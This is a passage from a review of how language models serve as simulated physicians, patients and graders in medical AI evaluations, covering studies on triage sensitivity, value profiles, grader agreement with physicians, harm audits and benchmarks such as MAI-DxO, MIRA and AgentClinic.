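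By contrast, changing the format affected the students more than the models. The researchers had GPT-4 turn cases into doctor-patient conversations, and then into summaries of what the patient had said. With the summaries, students recommended managing at home over 30% more and tests or referrals about 20% less, while the models' average recommendations hardly moved. This matters for simulated consultations, where everything the physician reads from the assistant is AI-generated. The summaries may have left out important facts, in which case the students were reacting sensibly to what remained. Whatever the reason, a simulated physician would not have shown the large change seen in the students' responses.

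The second study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten practising physicians who had an average of 12 years' experience. Three physicians read each version of a case. They agreed 92.7% of the time on the original versions (kappa 0.84) and between 90.5% and 93.6% of the time on the altered ones.

The physicians' kappa was more than twice the students'. Many of the cases also differed between the two studies, so the studies cannot show how much of the gap is due to experience. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about using students to estimate how much physicians disagree. The studies also suggest that how much disagreement a simulation loses depends on the task, since physicians disagreed little on broad triage decisions but a great deal on the ValuePrism dilemmas.

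To compare sensitivity, the researchers kept only the cases in which most physicians gave the same answer before and after the change. They then measured the accuracy of both physicians and models against the physicians' original majority answer.

| | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
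| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

In one case, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch, and none of the five models recommended a test or referral. When the patient described the same symptoms with more hedging, all five recommended one. Most of the physicians recommended no test or referral for either version.

The choice of cases favours the physicians, because it excludes every case in which their majority changed. That removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the alteration. Different physicians read the different versions, so some of those changes were probably ordinary disagreement between people. Across all cases, changing or removing the patient's gender lowered the physicians' accuracy by an average of 2.2 points. Llama's fell by the same amount and GPT-4o's by 3.4 points. Qwen and DeepSeek were clearly more sensitive to irrelevant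 details, losing 10.4 and 15.0 points. The physicians' figure may be too high, since their own answers to the original versions were used as the correct ones.

The prompt in this second study described the models as a clinical decision support system, so the results apply only indirectly to simulated physicians. They do count against rewording each case until the simulated physician's answers vary, which is one possible remedy. Physicians disagree about the same text, so a model that changes its answer when the patient sounds more anxious adds variation without representing any of those physicians.

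### A panel of different models

A developer could instead use several models, each standing for one physician, but early evidence was discouraging. For *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues gave multiple-choice ethics questions to 12 physicians and three models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3). Physicians agreed with one another on 55.9% of answers and with the models on 57.9%, while the models agreed with one another on 76.8%.

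Each model thus agreed with the physicians about as much as the physicians agreed with each other, but the three models agreed with each other far more. The models had also written the questions, which may have made it easier for them to agree. Soffer and colleagues took the models' agreement as a sign that they might be useful ethics consultants, but the same agreement is a defect in a simulated panel of physicians.

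ValuePrism offers a more hopeful answer, because its authors also estimated how much weight each respondent gave to four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They marked each option +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. They then found the weights that best predicted a respondent's choices:

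log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of weight × (mark for option 1 − mark for option 2)

In a psychiatric emergency, for example, holding a patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. A respondent who repeatedly rejects such options gets a higher weight for autonomy or justice. The researchers converted each respondent's weights into a profile of shares that add up to 100%.

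By this measure, the models differed from one another about as much as physicians did. The average distance between two profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.100 for models and 0.114 for physicians, a difference that chance could easily explain. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' pooled profile than 95% of individual physicians were. A panel of different models might therefore recover some of the spread that repeated runs of one model lose. Chandak and colleagues discuss using such panels to advise clinicians but leave open whether they would work.

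Models with different profiles can still make the same decisions. Depending on the pair, two models chose the same option in 60 to 92% of the cases, and two physicians did so in 38 to 82%. A simulated consultation depends on the decisions, so a panel of these models would still be too uniform, though much less so than one model repeated.

The models also all gave autonomy less weight than the physicians did as a group. Autonomy made up 43.7% of the physicians' pooled profile, while the highest share among the 12 models was Gemini 3 Pro's 31.2%. Of the 25 physicians, 17 gave autonomy more weight than Gemini 3 Pro did. A panel of these models would not represent the physicians most inclined to follow a patient's wishes, and adding more models with the same leaning would not help. The individual profiles are rough. Each physician's is based on only 50 answers, and when a second set of physicians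 marked the options again, the top value changed for half of the models. But the gap in autonomy is wide, and the four models furthest from the physicians all gave it very little weight.

The finding that most models fall within the physicians' range also depends on the statistical method. In a second analysis, which estimated all the profiles together, the physicians' range was narrower, and only Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were more likely than not to fall within it.

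A mixed panel is still better than repeated runs for testing how an assistant handles disagreement. It needs rechecking as models change, because replacing one version with the next can change the panel's views as well as its competence. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases, and its estimated weight on autonomy was about twice as high.

### From values to diagnosis

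None of these surveys compared how much physicians' diagnoses vary with how much a simulated physician's do. The ValuePrism reviewers removed cases that depended on clinical evidence, the preventive-care survey asked about priorities, and the ethics questions did not involve diagnosis. The triage studies come closest, but they concerned what should happen next rather than what was wrong with the patient. The evidence that models are too uniform is therefore much stronger for choices that involve values than for diagnosis.

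The same method would work for diagnosis. Researchers could give physicians a set of cases, run each simulated physician on them repeatedly, and compare how often each diagnosis comes first. Entropy extends easily to more than two answers. The results would need a different interpretation, because physicians on both sides of a dilemma may be reasonable, while much of the spread in diagnoses consists of mistakes, even though physicians who grade diagnoses sometimes disagree about which are right.

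Losing that spread can distort the measured benefit of an assistant even if the simulated physician gives the most common answer in every case. Take 100 cases. In 80 of them, 70% of physicians reach the right diagnosis. In the other 20, only 30% do, and the rest all settle on the same wrong one. The average physician scores

(80 × 0.7) + (20 × 0.3) = 62

A simulated physician that always gives the most common diagnosis scores 80, because it is right in the first 80 cases and wrong in the rest. Suppose both kinds of physician get an assistant that is always right, and adopt its corrections at the rate in the CORA study, 64.3%. Real physicians would gain 38 × 0.643, or about 24 points. The simulated physician has only 20 errors to correct and would gain about 13, so the simulation would understate the assistant's real benefit by roughly half.

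## Models grading in a physician's place

A model grader's task is easier than a simulated user's because the consultation is already over. The grader receives the case, the finished answer and a scoring guide, often with a reference answer, and returns a score. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a grader of this kind on an American licensing examination in which students examine patients played by actors. In one case, a model playing the student meets a 46-year-old man with chest pain and asks where exactly the pain is and whether it spreads. The grader compares that question with a bank of questions a good student would ask, and with the student's earlier questions. It then writes a short reason and gives 1 point if the question matches one in the bank and has not already been asked, or 0 otherwise.

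Using a model as a grader avoids several problems with simulated users. Medical knowledge helps a grader, but a simulated user with too much of it leaves the assistant few mistakes to correct. A simulated user's hints can change the assistant's answer, while a grader only sees the answer after it is written. A grader is also easier to check, because a developer can have a physician and a model mark the same answer and compare their scores without running a trial.

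That comparison has to cover each thing the grader marks. In MedQA-CS, GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.90 for the student's questions, 0.92 for the choice of physical examinations and 0.78 for the diagnosis, but at only 0.47 for the closing conversation, in which the student explains the findings and answers difficult questions. The three experts' own scores for that conversation correlated at 0.86 to 0.89, so they shared a standard that GPT-4 failed to apply, although MedQA-CS attributes the low correlation to the subjectivity of that part. GPT-4o graded the closing conversation better than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.76, but graded the other three parts worse. Both models are old, but newer graders are just as uneven.

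### Leading models against 9,217 physician scores

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compares model and physician graders on five medical tasks. The researchers assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to 5,250 answers, most of them from published studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The researchers then had eight models mark the same answers using only the published scoring guides.

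Two of the five tasks, the conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and a set of real emergency cases, use a scale from 0 to 5 for how close a list of diagnoses comes to the right one. The Landmark cases, from the 2024 diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, are scored with a 19-point guide that also gives points for the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The Grey Matters cases test decisions about treatment and further tests, and NEJM Healer tests the reasoning in a consultation note. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point of each other on the 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the other tasks.

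| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM conference cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Landmark cases | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Grey Matters cases | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| NEJM Healer notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency cases | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

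PrecepTron is a grader that Buckley and colleagues trained from Qwen3-32B, a small open model. Among the three leading commercial models, Claude was the best grader on three tasks and the worst on the other two. On the Landmark cases, Claude agreed with physicians on 28% of answers, while Gemini agreed on 68%. A developer who had checked Claude only on the emergency cases would not have known about its low agreement with physicians on the Landmark cases.

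The percentages also make Gemini's result on the Landmark cases look better than it was. Gemini matched the physicians' rate of agreement, but its kappa was 0.80 and theirs was 0.92. This version of kappa gives more weight to large disagreements, so Gemini's misses were probably bigger. The comparison also favours the models because each physician was compared with other individual physicians, while the models were compared with a score the physicians had agreed on or with the average of the physicians' scores. An agreed or averaged score is easier to match because it contains less of any one person's inconsistency.

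Much of the disagreement on the Landmark cases came from how generously each grader marked. Physicians and Gemini both gave an average of 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A grader that took 17 points off every answer would almost never come within 10% of the physicians' score, but it would rank the answers in the same order as the physicians. Claude and GPT-5 may therefore be better at ranking systems than their agreement rates of 28% and 30% suggest.

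But a grader's severity changes with the task, so no fixed correction would solve the problem. Claude's average score was 17 points below the physicians' on the NEJM conference cases but 4 points above theirs on the emergency cases. Gemini was 11 points too harsh on the conference cases and 5 points too generous on the Healer notes.

These differences are large compared with the effects that developers want to measure. If a developer switched graders from Claude to Gemini between two versions of a product, the score on the Landmark cases could rise by 17 points with no change in the answers. When Everett and colleagues reused the 2024 cases, seeing the AI's analysis first raised physicians' scores by 10 points. Using one grader throughout avoids this problem only if the grader is equally strict with every system. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*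 (2026) warns that a model might favour its own answers, which could distort comparisons even when overall agreement is high. Buckley and colleagues looked for this bias on four of their tasks and found no consistent sign of it.

Models can even get the ranking of tools wrong. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared pairs of answers to clinicians' questions without knowing which tool had written them, and leading models then compared the same pairs. The models generally picked the same winner as the specialists, but they ordered the other tools differently and gave larger margins of victory. Combining the models into a panel did not help, since the average correlation was −0.067.

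Graders that agree with each other may share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model graders accepted more answers than the stricter of two independent clinicians did.

### Training on a few scored cases

Buckley and colleagues closed much of the gap by training a grader on a small number of physicians' scores. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. They trained a separate set for each scoring guide. The training scores came from 2 to 46 cases per task. Agreement improved on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points.

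For the Landmark cases, the researchers trained the model on 93 scored answers to two cases. On the other cases, agreement rose from 46% to 61% and kappa from 0.62 to 0.80. The model probably learned how this panel marked, such as how much supporting evidence earned full points, because two cases can't teach it much medicine. The test was narrow, since only four Landmark cases and three Grey Matters cases remained after training.

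The usual alternative, putting the examples in the prompt, was unreliable here. Adding five scored examples to Qwen3-32B's prompt lowered its agreement on the Healer notes from 76% to 67%. An automatic search for a better prompt lowered agreement on the Grey Matters cases from 72% to 63%. Both tests used the small open model, so a leading model might learn more from the same examples.

Physicians had given most of the training answers high marks, so a model could do well by giving nearly everything a high mark. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the rarer low and middling scores during training. When they left that step out, agreement on the Healer notes hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51. On the emergency cases, kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 even with the step included, although the rate of agreement rose. The researchers recommend that anyone with a new task start with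 50 to 100 scored answers, including some poor ones, and have at least two physicians mark each.

### Reproducing five published studies

Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to regrade the answers from five well-known studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. The main findings held in all five. GPT-4, for example, again did as well as or better than physicians with conventional resources in the two trials by Goh and colleagues.

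This is good evidence that a trained grader can take over marking a study once physicians have marked part of it. A developer could compare a new model with the old results without reconvening the original panel. Using a trained grader also makes much larger experiments practical, such as one on how little of a case GPT-5 needs to read to score well.

It doesn't show that the original findings were correct. PrecepTron learned from the physicians who marked those studies, so it would share any biases they had, such as being too lenient or preferring a certain style of answer. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training a second version on scores from a different panel, such as specialists instead of generalists, to see whether a conclusion changes. Matching group averages is also an easy test to pass, because a grader that is too harsh on some answers and too generous on others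 can still get the average right.

In the trials by Goh and colleagues, real physicians had already consulted GPT-4 and written their answers. PrecepTron only graded those answers and did not simulate the physicians, so the successful reproduction doesn't show whether a model could replace them.

### Narrow tasks with explicit rules

Model graders do best when the question is narrow and the rules leave little to judgement. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a grader on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and an assistant that answers questions about their operations. The grader first decided whether a question was within the assistant's remit. It then checked the answer against approved guidance if it was, or checked that the assistant had declined or redirected the patient if it wasn't. Two physicians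 had already sorted each exchange into the four categories these checks produce, settling their differences by discussion.

The grader chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Collaco and colleagues had refined its prompt on 132 questions invented by physicians, adding definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases, and then left it unchanged for the real patients. They did not train the grader on scored answers, so prompting can evidently be enough when physicians can write down their standard.

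Physicians judged 72.2% of the assistant's responses correct, and the grader judged 71.1% correct. The scores were close partly because the grader's errors offset each other. It rejected 50 responses that the physicians had accepted and accepted 35 that they had rejected. A hospital could ignore these errors when estimating the assistant's overall accuracy, but if it used the grader to find bad responses, it would miss about one in ten of them. Half of the 50 wrongly rejected responses were relevant but did not answer the exact question, which a patient might also have found unsatisfactory.

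The assistant and the grader both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the grader saw the same extracts of guidance the assistant had used, along with other material. If the model misinterprets a drug instruction, it could make the mistake as the assistant and then approve it as the grader. The high agreement with physicians suggests this was uncommon here, but the result may not hold for an assistant built on another model.

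In ophthalmology, a model grader judged accuracy well and completeness less well. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, collected 400 questions about eyes from YouTube comments and had four models answer them. Two other models marked each answer against a reference, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident then marked a sample of 640 answers, in which wrong answers were overrepresented so that they were about as common as right ones.

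| | Grader and senior ophthalmologist | Grader and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

The figures are kappas. The senior ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers, which guaranteed some of the grader's agreement with that rater on accuracy. The grader's agreement with the resident is better evidence, and it was nearly as high.

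The result for empathy is surprising because *Artificial Authority*, a review of model graders in health care, found that they usually match clinicians on concrete matters, such as whether the facts support a statement, but do worse on empathy and harm. The scale may explain the difference. Bulla and colleagues gave the top mark for explicitly acknowledging the patient's feelings, which is easy to spot in a text but is weak evidence that a patient would feel understood.

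A grader's good result on one criterion doesn't show that it is reliable on the others. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Williams and others, in which the best of several graders matched clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria when marking answers to community health workers' questions. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a grader separately for each criterion.

### The widest gap is on potential harm

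Harm is the most important criterion, and graders look weakest on it. Chen and colleagues measured this in an audit called ClinTraj. They replayed 300 cases step by step, including 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology ward, 96 from MIMIC-IV and 108 teaching cases. At each step, an AI system saw only what clinicians could have known by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. Seven systems worked through the Chinese cases and four through the rest, which produced 1,289 runs.

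The grader, Qwen3.8-27B, marked every decision using the evidence available at that step, the patient's eventual diagnosis and a physician-written guide to the disease. It rated each part of the decision for clinical validity and for potential harm, with harm scored from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The decision as a whole took the highest harm rating of any part, and was classed as potentially unsafe if that rating was 2 or more.

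Clinicians then corrected the grader's rates. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds, from a group of ten, marked every decision in 300 runs, and the middle score counted. Senior physicians settled cases where the scores were far apart or an annotator disputed a critical action. The researchers had deliberately oversampled runs that the grader had flagged, so they weighted the results to correct for this. For example, if they had sampled one run in four from a group, each sampled run counted as four.

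| What they judged | Grader with clinicians (kappa) | Annotators with each other (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable final diagnosis | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Clinical validity | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Potential harm | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Alpha is a statistic related to kappa that can be used when the group of raters changes. The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the alphas for validity and harm are calculated from the full rating scales and the kappas from yes-or-no versions. Still, the annotators clearly had trouble agreeing with each other. In a pilot, all ten rated the same 50 decisions, and their kappa on whether a decision was potentially unsafe was 0.16.

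The clinicians' disagreements do not explain why the grader was stricter than they were. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated 23.5% unsafe, and they gave a lower rating to 71% of the decisions it had rated severe. The results also depend on which model does the grading. In a subset of runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B found at least one potentially unsafe decision in 98.0% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 74.5%.

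The audit's main finding, based on the clinicians' corrected figures, is that many runs ending in an acceptable diagnosis had included at least one potentially harmful decision. The share was 55.2% for the Chinese hospital cases, 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The margins are wide, from 42.9 to 66.9% for the Chinese cases. A long stay also gives a system more chances to make a bad decision. The most common fault was leaving out something urgent.

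Grading only the final diagnosis can therefore rank systems wrongly on safety. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the hospital cases, but it also made potentially harmful decisions along the way more often. A grader for harm could detect this problem, but it is much harder to trust than a grader for diagnoses, which is fairly easy to validate.

### Corrections written by a model

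Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a supervisor intervenes, using a model as the supervisor. Starting from a system's first error, they continued each case in four ways: with no feedback, with a bare instruction to reconsider, with a structured correction, and with the same correction in ordinary prose. A model drafted the corrections from the evidence available at that point, the system's decision, and the grader's description of the error. Clinicians assessed the results in 150 cases of error.

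| Feedback | Error resolved at the next step | New potentially unsafe problem within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Instruction to reconsider | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The prose version resolved 72.6% of errors, about as many as the structured one. Rejecting a decision without explanation barely helped. Corrections fixed most errors, but new problems followed more often, and only 39.6% of corrected cases ended in a fully safe recovery. One likely reason is that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it outdated.

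The clinicians rated 72% of the drafted corrections valid and found that 9% introduced a new risk. More seriously, they confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. In the other 66, the simulated supervisor may have been correcting a decision that was not wrong. The advantage of a correction over a bare rejection was slightly larger in the confirmed cases, so the main result still holds.

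Because the experiment supplied a correction every time, these figures measure what detailed feedback can do once it is given, not how well physicians would supervise the same systems. In the Kenyan clinics, by contrast, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final record. The annotators could write their own corrections before seeing the model's. Replaying the cases with those corrections would directly test whether the model's can substitute for them.

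Using the model grader alone would have exaggerated both effects. By its grading, structured corrections resolved 86.2% of errors on the hospital cases and led to new problems in 45.1% of cases. The clinicians' figures were 74.0% and 28.0%.

### How much physicians disagree

Model graders can match physicians only as far as physicians agree with one another. HealthBench is a large set of medical conversations for testing AI. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's response met a given criterion, such as seeking missing context. For 22.5% of the combinations of response and criterion, the physicians did not all agree.

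Agreement of 77.5% sounds respectable, but physicians passed 77% of responses, so two of them marking at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. Nearly all the combinations had exactly two graders, which gives a kappa of roughly

(0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36

Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly help, because differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% is variation that Borgohain and Mariathas's model left unexplained, though they treat it as disagreement specific to the case. It includes differences in quality between responses, a physician's reaction to a particular response, and inconsistency in how a physician would mark the same response at different times. No physician marked a response twice, so the analysis can't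 separate these.

They did find one cause of disagreement that developers can address. When a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Supplying the missing details should make physicians' marks more consistent and a grader easier to check, but the effect is modest, explaining only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

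A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, although researchers, including Buckley and colleagues, often treat agreement between physicians as the upper limit. Suppose that 80% of physicians would pass a certain answer. Two physicians chosen at random agree on it 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a grader that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random physician 80% of the time. This may be why the ophthalmology grader agreed with each specialist on accuracy more than the specialists agreed with each other.

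### Matching physicians and being right

Agreement with physicians is also weaker evidence of correctness when the physicians are often wrong. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk under European guidelines. Their agreement with an expert-adjudicated standard, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, with a pooled value of 0.52. Five of the eleven models tested matched or exceeded the pooled value, which reflects the typical clinician in the study and is far below the best clinician's 0.93.

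The task there was classifying patients, but a model that grades answers faces the same problem. If it learns from a clinician with a kappa of 0.15, it can reproduce that clinician's marks perfectly and still be nearly useless. Two graders with the same kappa may also make different mistakes, one misjudging minor omissions and the other dangerous doses.

A developer can often check a grader's marks for a diagnosis against something other than opinion, such as a biopsy result or the course of the illness. They can also insert a known error, such as a tenfold overdose, into a good answer and see whether the grader catches it. Marks for potential harm are harder to check because they concern what might have happened to a patient, and experienced clinicians disagree about what counts as potentially harmful. A harm rate from a model grader is therefore meaningful only alongside named clinicians'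 marks on the same decisions, including those on which the clinicians disagreed.

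## What reported diagnostic accuracy then means

In many diagnostic evaluations, grading is one of several roles that models play. A model may also play the patient and report the test results, and each role can raise or lower the score. To interpret a reported accuracy, a reader needs to know who or what supplied the findings, chose the tests, made the diagnosis and graded it.

### Three headline figures

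In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into consultations. The doctor, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, was right in up to 85.5% of cases, while 21 physicians averaged 19.9%.

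MAI-DxO has one model play a panel of five physicians, who rank the likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to expensive tests and check for consistency. The panel is part of the product, so it does not show how the system would work with a physician using it. The panel also added less accuracy than one might infer from the headline figure of 85.5%, which came from running several panels and combining their answers. OpenAI's o3, the underlying model, scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with one panel, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the panel cut the average cost of visits and tests from $7,850 to $4,735.

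*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tests MIRA, a system that runs on GPT-4o, on emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. MIRA interviews a simulated patient and works inside a closed copy of a hospital record system, where it can order tests, prescribe drugs and schedule operations. It reached the right diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases. On the 311 cases that physicians also worked through, it scored 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a second group of six, most of them residents.

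The third example is *AgentClinic*, whose journal version appeared in 2026. On 215 cases adapted from American licensing examinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1% and three physicians averaged 54%.

| | Sequential Diagnosis | AgentClinic | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the findings | A model with the whole case file | Models playing the patient and reporting tests | A model playing the patient, plus hospital records |
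| Who chose the tests and decided | The AI, or a physician without it | The AI, or a physician without it | The AI, or a physician without it |
| Who graded | A model (o3) | A model | A model, with a physician checking a sample |
| AI's accuracy | 85.5% | 62.1% | 87.8% |
| Physicians' accuracy | 19.9% | 54% | 78.1% |

### Results for tests that nobody performed

A written case contains only the results of tests that the real clinicians ordered, so the designers of an interactive version have to decide what happens when a doctor asks for a different test. Nori and colleagues at first had the program reply "Not Available", but they found that doctors could tell from this which tests the real clinicians hadn't ordered, and that it discouraged reasonable alternative approaches. So they had the "gatekeeper", a model that has the whole case file including the diagnosis, invent a plausible result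 without saying that it was invented.

Physicians then reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that revealed the diagnosis. But no review could show whether the invented results matched what the patient's tests would have shown, because nobody had done those tests. The gatekeeper also has the diagnosis, so the results it invents may fit that diagnosis more neatly than real results, which include false positives and chance abnormalities. If they do, extra tests help more with diagnosis in the simulation than in a hospital.

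MIRA's record system returns "N/A" for any test missing from the patient's record. In the published peer reviews of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, one referee listed this among the ways the simulation lacked clinical realism. The referee suggested that a clinician play the record system and supply the missing results.

Ferber and colleagues replied that N/A was a deliberate safeguard. To invent good results, a second model would have to understand drug effects, interactions and coexisting diseases, and its output would be extremely hard to check. Some patients were taking more than 20 drugs, so even small inaccuracies could spread through later decisions. They added that physicians have to manage without a test when a laboratory machine is down or a sample is spoiled.

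The reply is a good argument against inventing results, but it does not address the clue Microsoft's researchers noticed. Unlike a machine breakdown, which happens regardless of the patient's illness, a missing result often means that the treating physicians saw no need for the test. Ferber and colleagues made the clue stronger by excluding appendicitis cases without abdominal imaging and pneumonia cases without chest imaging, so an N/A for abdominal imaging is evidence against appendicitis. It is unknown whether MIRA or the physicians picked up on this. Running the same cases under both rules would show how much the scores depend on the clue.

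The simulated patient raises a similar problem because it answers from the history in the discharge summary, which a physician wrote after the hospital stay. Another referee objected that this makes the patient a "perfect historian" who describes symptoms more clearly and logically than a sick person would. In response, Ferber and colleagues rephrased 622 questions and found that the patient's answers stayed consistent in 99.4% of cases. A physician also read all 933 conversations and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis too early.

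These checks show that the patient sticks to the summary, but they don't address the objection to the summary itself. Ferber and colleagues argue that any remaining tidiness in the history affects MIRA and the physicians equally, since all of them talked to the same patient. But a language model may benefit more from a tidy written history than a physician who is used to watching and examining people.

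In *AgentClinic*, the doctor's score depended on which model played the patient. With GPT-4 as the doctor, the diagnosis was right in 52% of cases when GPT-4 played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. As the patient, GPT-4 added new details more often, while GPT-3.5 tended to repeat the question back. Two AgentClinic scores are therefore comparable only if the same models played the simulated parts. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reused the benchmark with GPT-4o-mini as patient, test reporter and grader, so its results do not belong in the same ranking as the original ones.

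All three evaluations also leave out the consequences of decisions, so a doctor who gives the wrong drug gets the same test results afterwards as one who gives the right drug. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation*, by Kim, Zou and colleagues, proposes a digital hospital to capture these cascading effects. It would need a model of how patients respond to treatment, which is harder to validate than a fixed record.

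### The effect of having to ask

A model's accuracy can drop severely when it has to collect the facts itself. In the worst case in *AgentClinic*, a model's accuracy in the interactive version was less than a tenth of its accuracy on the original examination questions. Part of this drop comes from removing the multiple-choice answers that the original questions offered. The comparison by Mohamed and colleagues, in which having to interview the patient roughly halved GPT-4o's accuracy, is a better guide to the effect of interviewing.

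Scores on the original questions also poorly predicted which models would do well interactively. A hospital that chose a model by its examination score could easily get one that is bad at taking a history.

With GPT-4 as the doctor, the conversations brought out 67% of the relevant information on average, 72% when the diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. Missing facts probably caused some of the errors, but the nine-point difference is too small to explain most of them. In many cases, the model must have reached the wrong diagnosis despite having most of the facts.

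The score also depends heavily on a setting that the designers choose, the number of turns the doctor may take before giving a diagnosis.

| Maximum number of turns | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 38% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 25 | 48% |
| 30 | 43% |

Halving the turn limit from 20 to 10 halved GPT-4's accuracy on the same cases. Part of the loss came from consultations in which GPT-4 ran out of turns before giving a diagnosis. GPT-4 did best at the standard limit of 20, but another model might do best at a different limit.

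Small additions to a model can affect accuracy as much as the turn limit does. A notebook for carrying notes from one case to the next nearly doubled Llama 3 70B's accuracy, to 41.1%, but lowered GPT-3.5's. A reported score therefore applies to a model with the tools and settings used in the test, and a developer who changes them has to test again.

The choice of tests complicates the comparison between MIRA and physicians. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the patients' records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. One referee suspected that MIRA was more accurate only because it ordered more tests. Ferber and colleagues answered that the extra orders were cheap blood tests and that the physicians, if anything, ordered slightly more imaging.

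Some of MIRA's lead in accuracy may come from the interface, which made ordering tests more work for the physicians than for the AI. Hospitals let physicians order a standard panel of blood tests at once, but Ferber and colleagues left panels out to make the task harder for the AI. The physicians had to tick individual boxes from a list of 246 tests, whereas MIRA could write a long list in a single request. A physician who would routinely order a full panel might therefore have ticked only a few boxes.

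### The physicians in the comparison

A claim that an AI outperformed physicians also depends on which physicians took part and what they were allowed to use. In Microsoft's study, the 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. None could use search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban these, because the cases and their answers are online, but physicians in practice look things up, ask colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists.

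The 19.9% therefore measures how well generalists diagnose rare diseases from memory. Even the best of the 21 physicians reached only 41%, so the AI would probably have kept a large lead over generalists with textbooks. The size of that lead is unknown, and the measured gap of 65.6 points is a poor estimate of it. The gap is an even worse estimate of how much physicians would gain from using MAI-DxO, because that also depends on how often they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

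The physicians also worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's headline scores cover all 304. This difference does not seem to have favoured the AI, which did slightly better on the 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its success.

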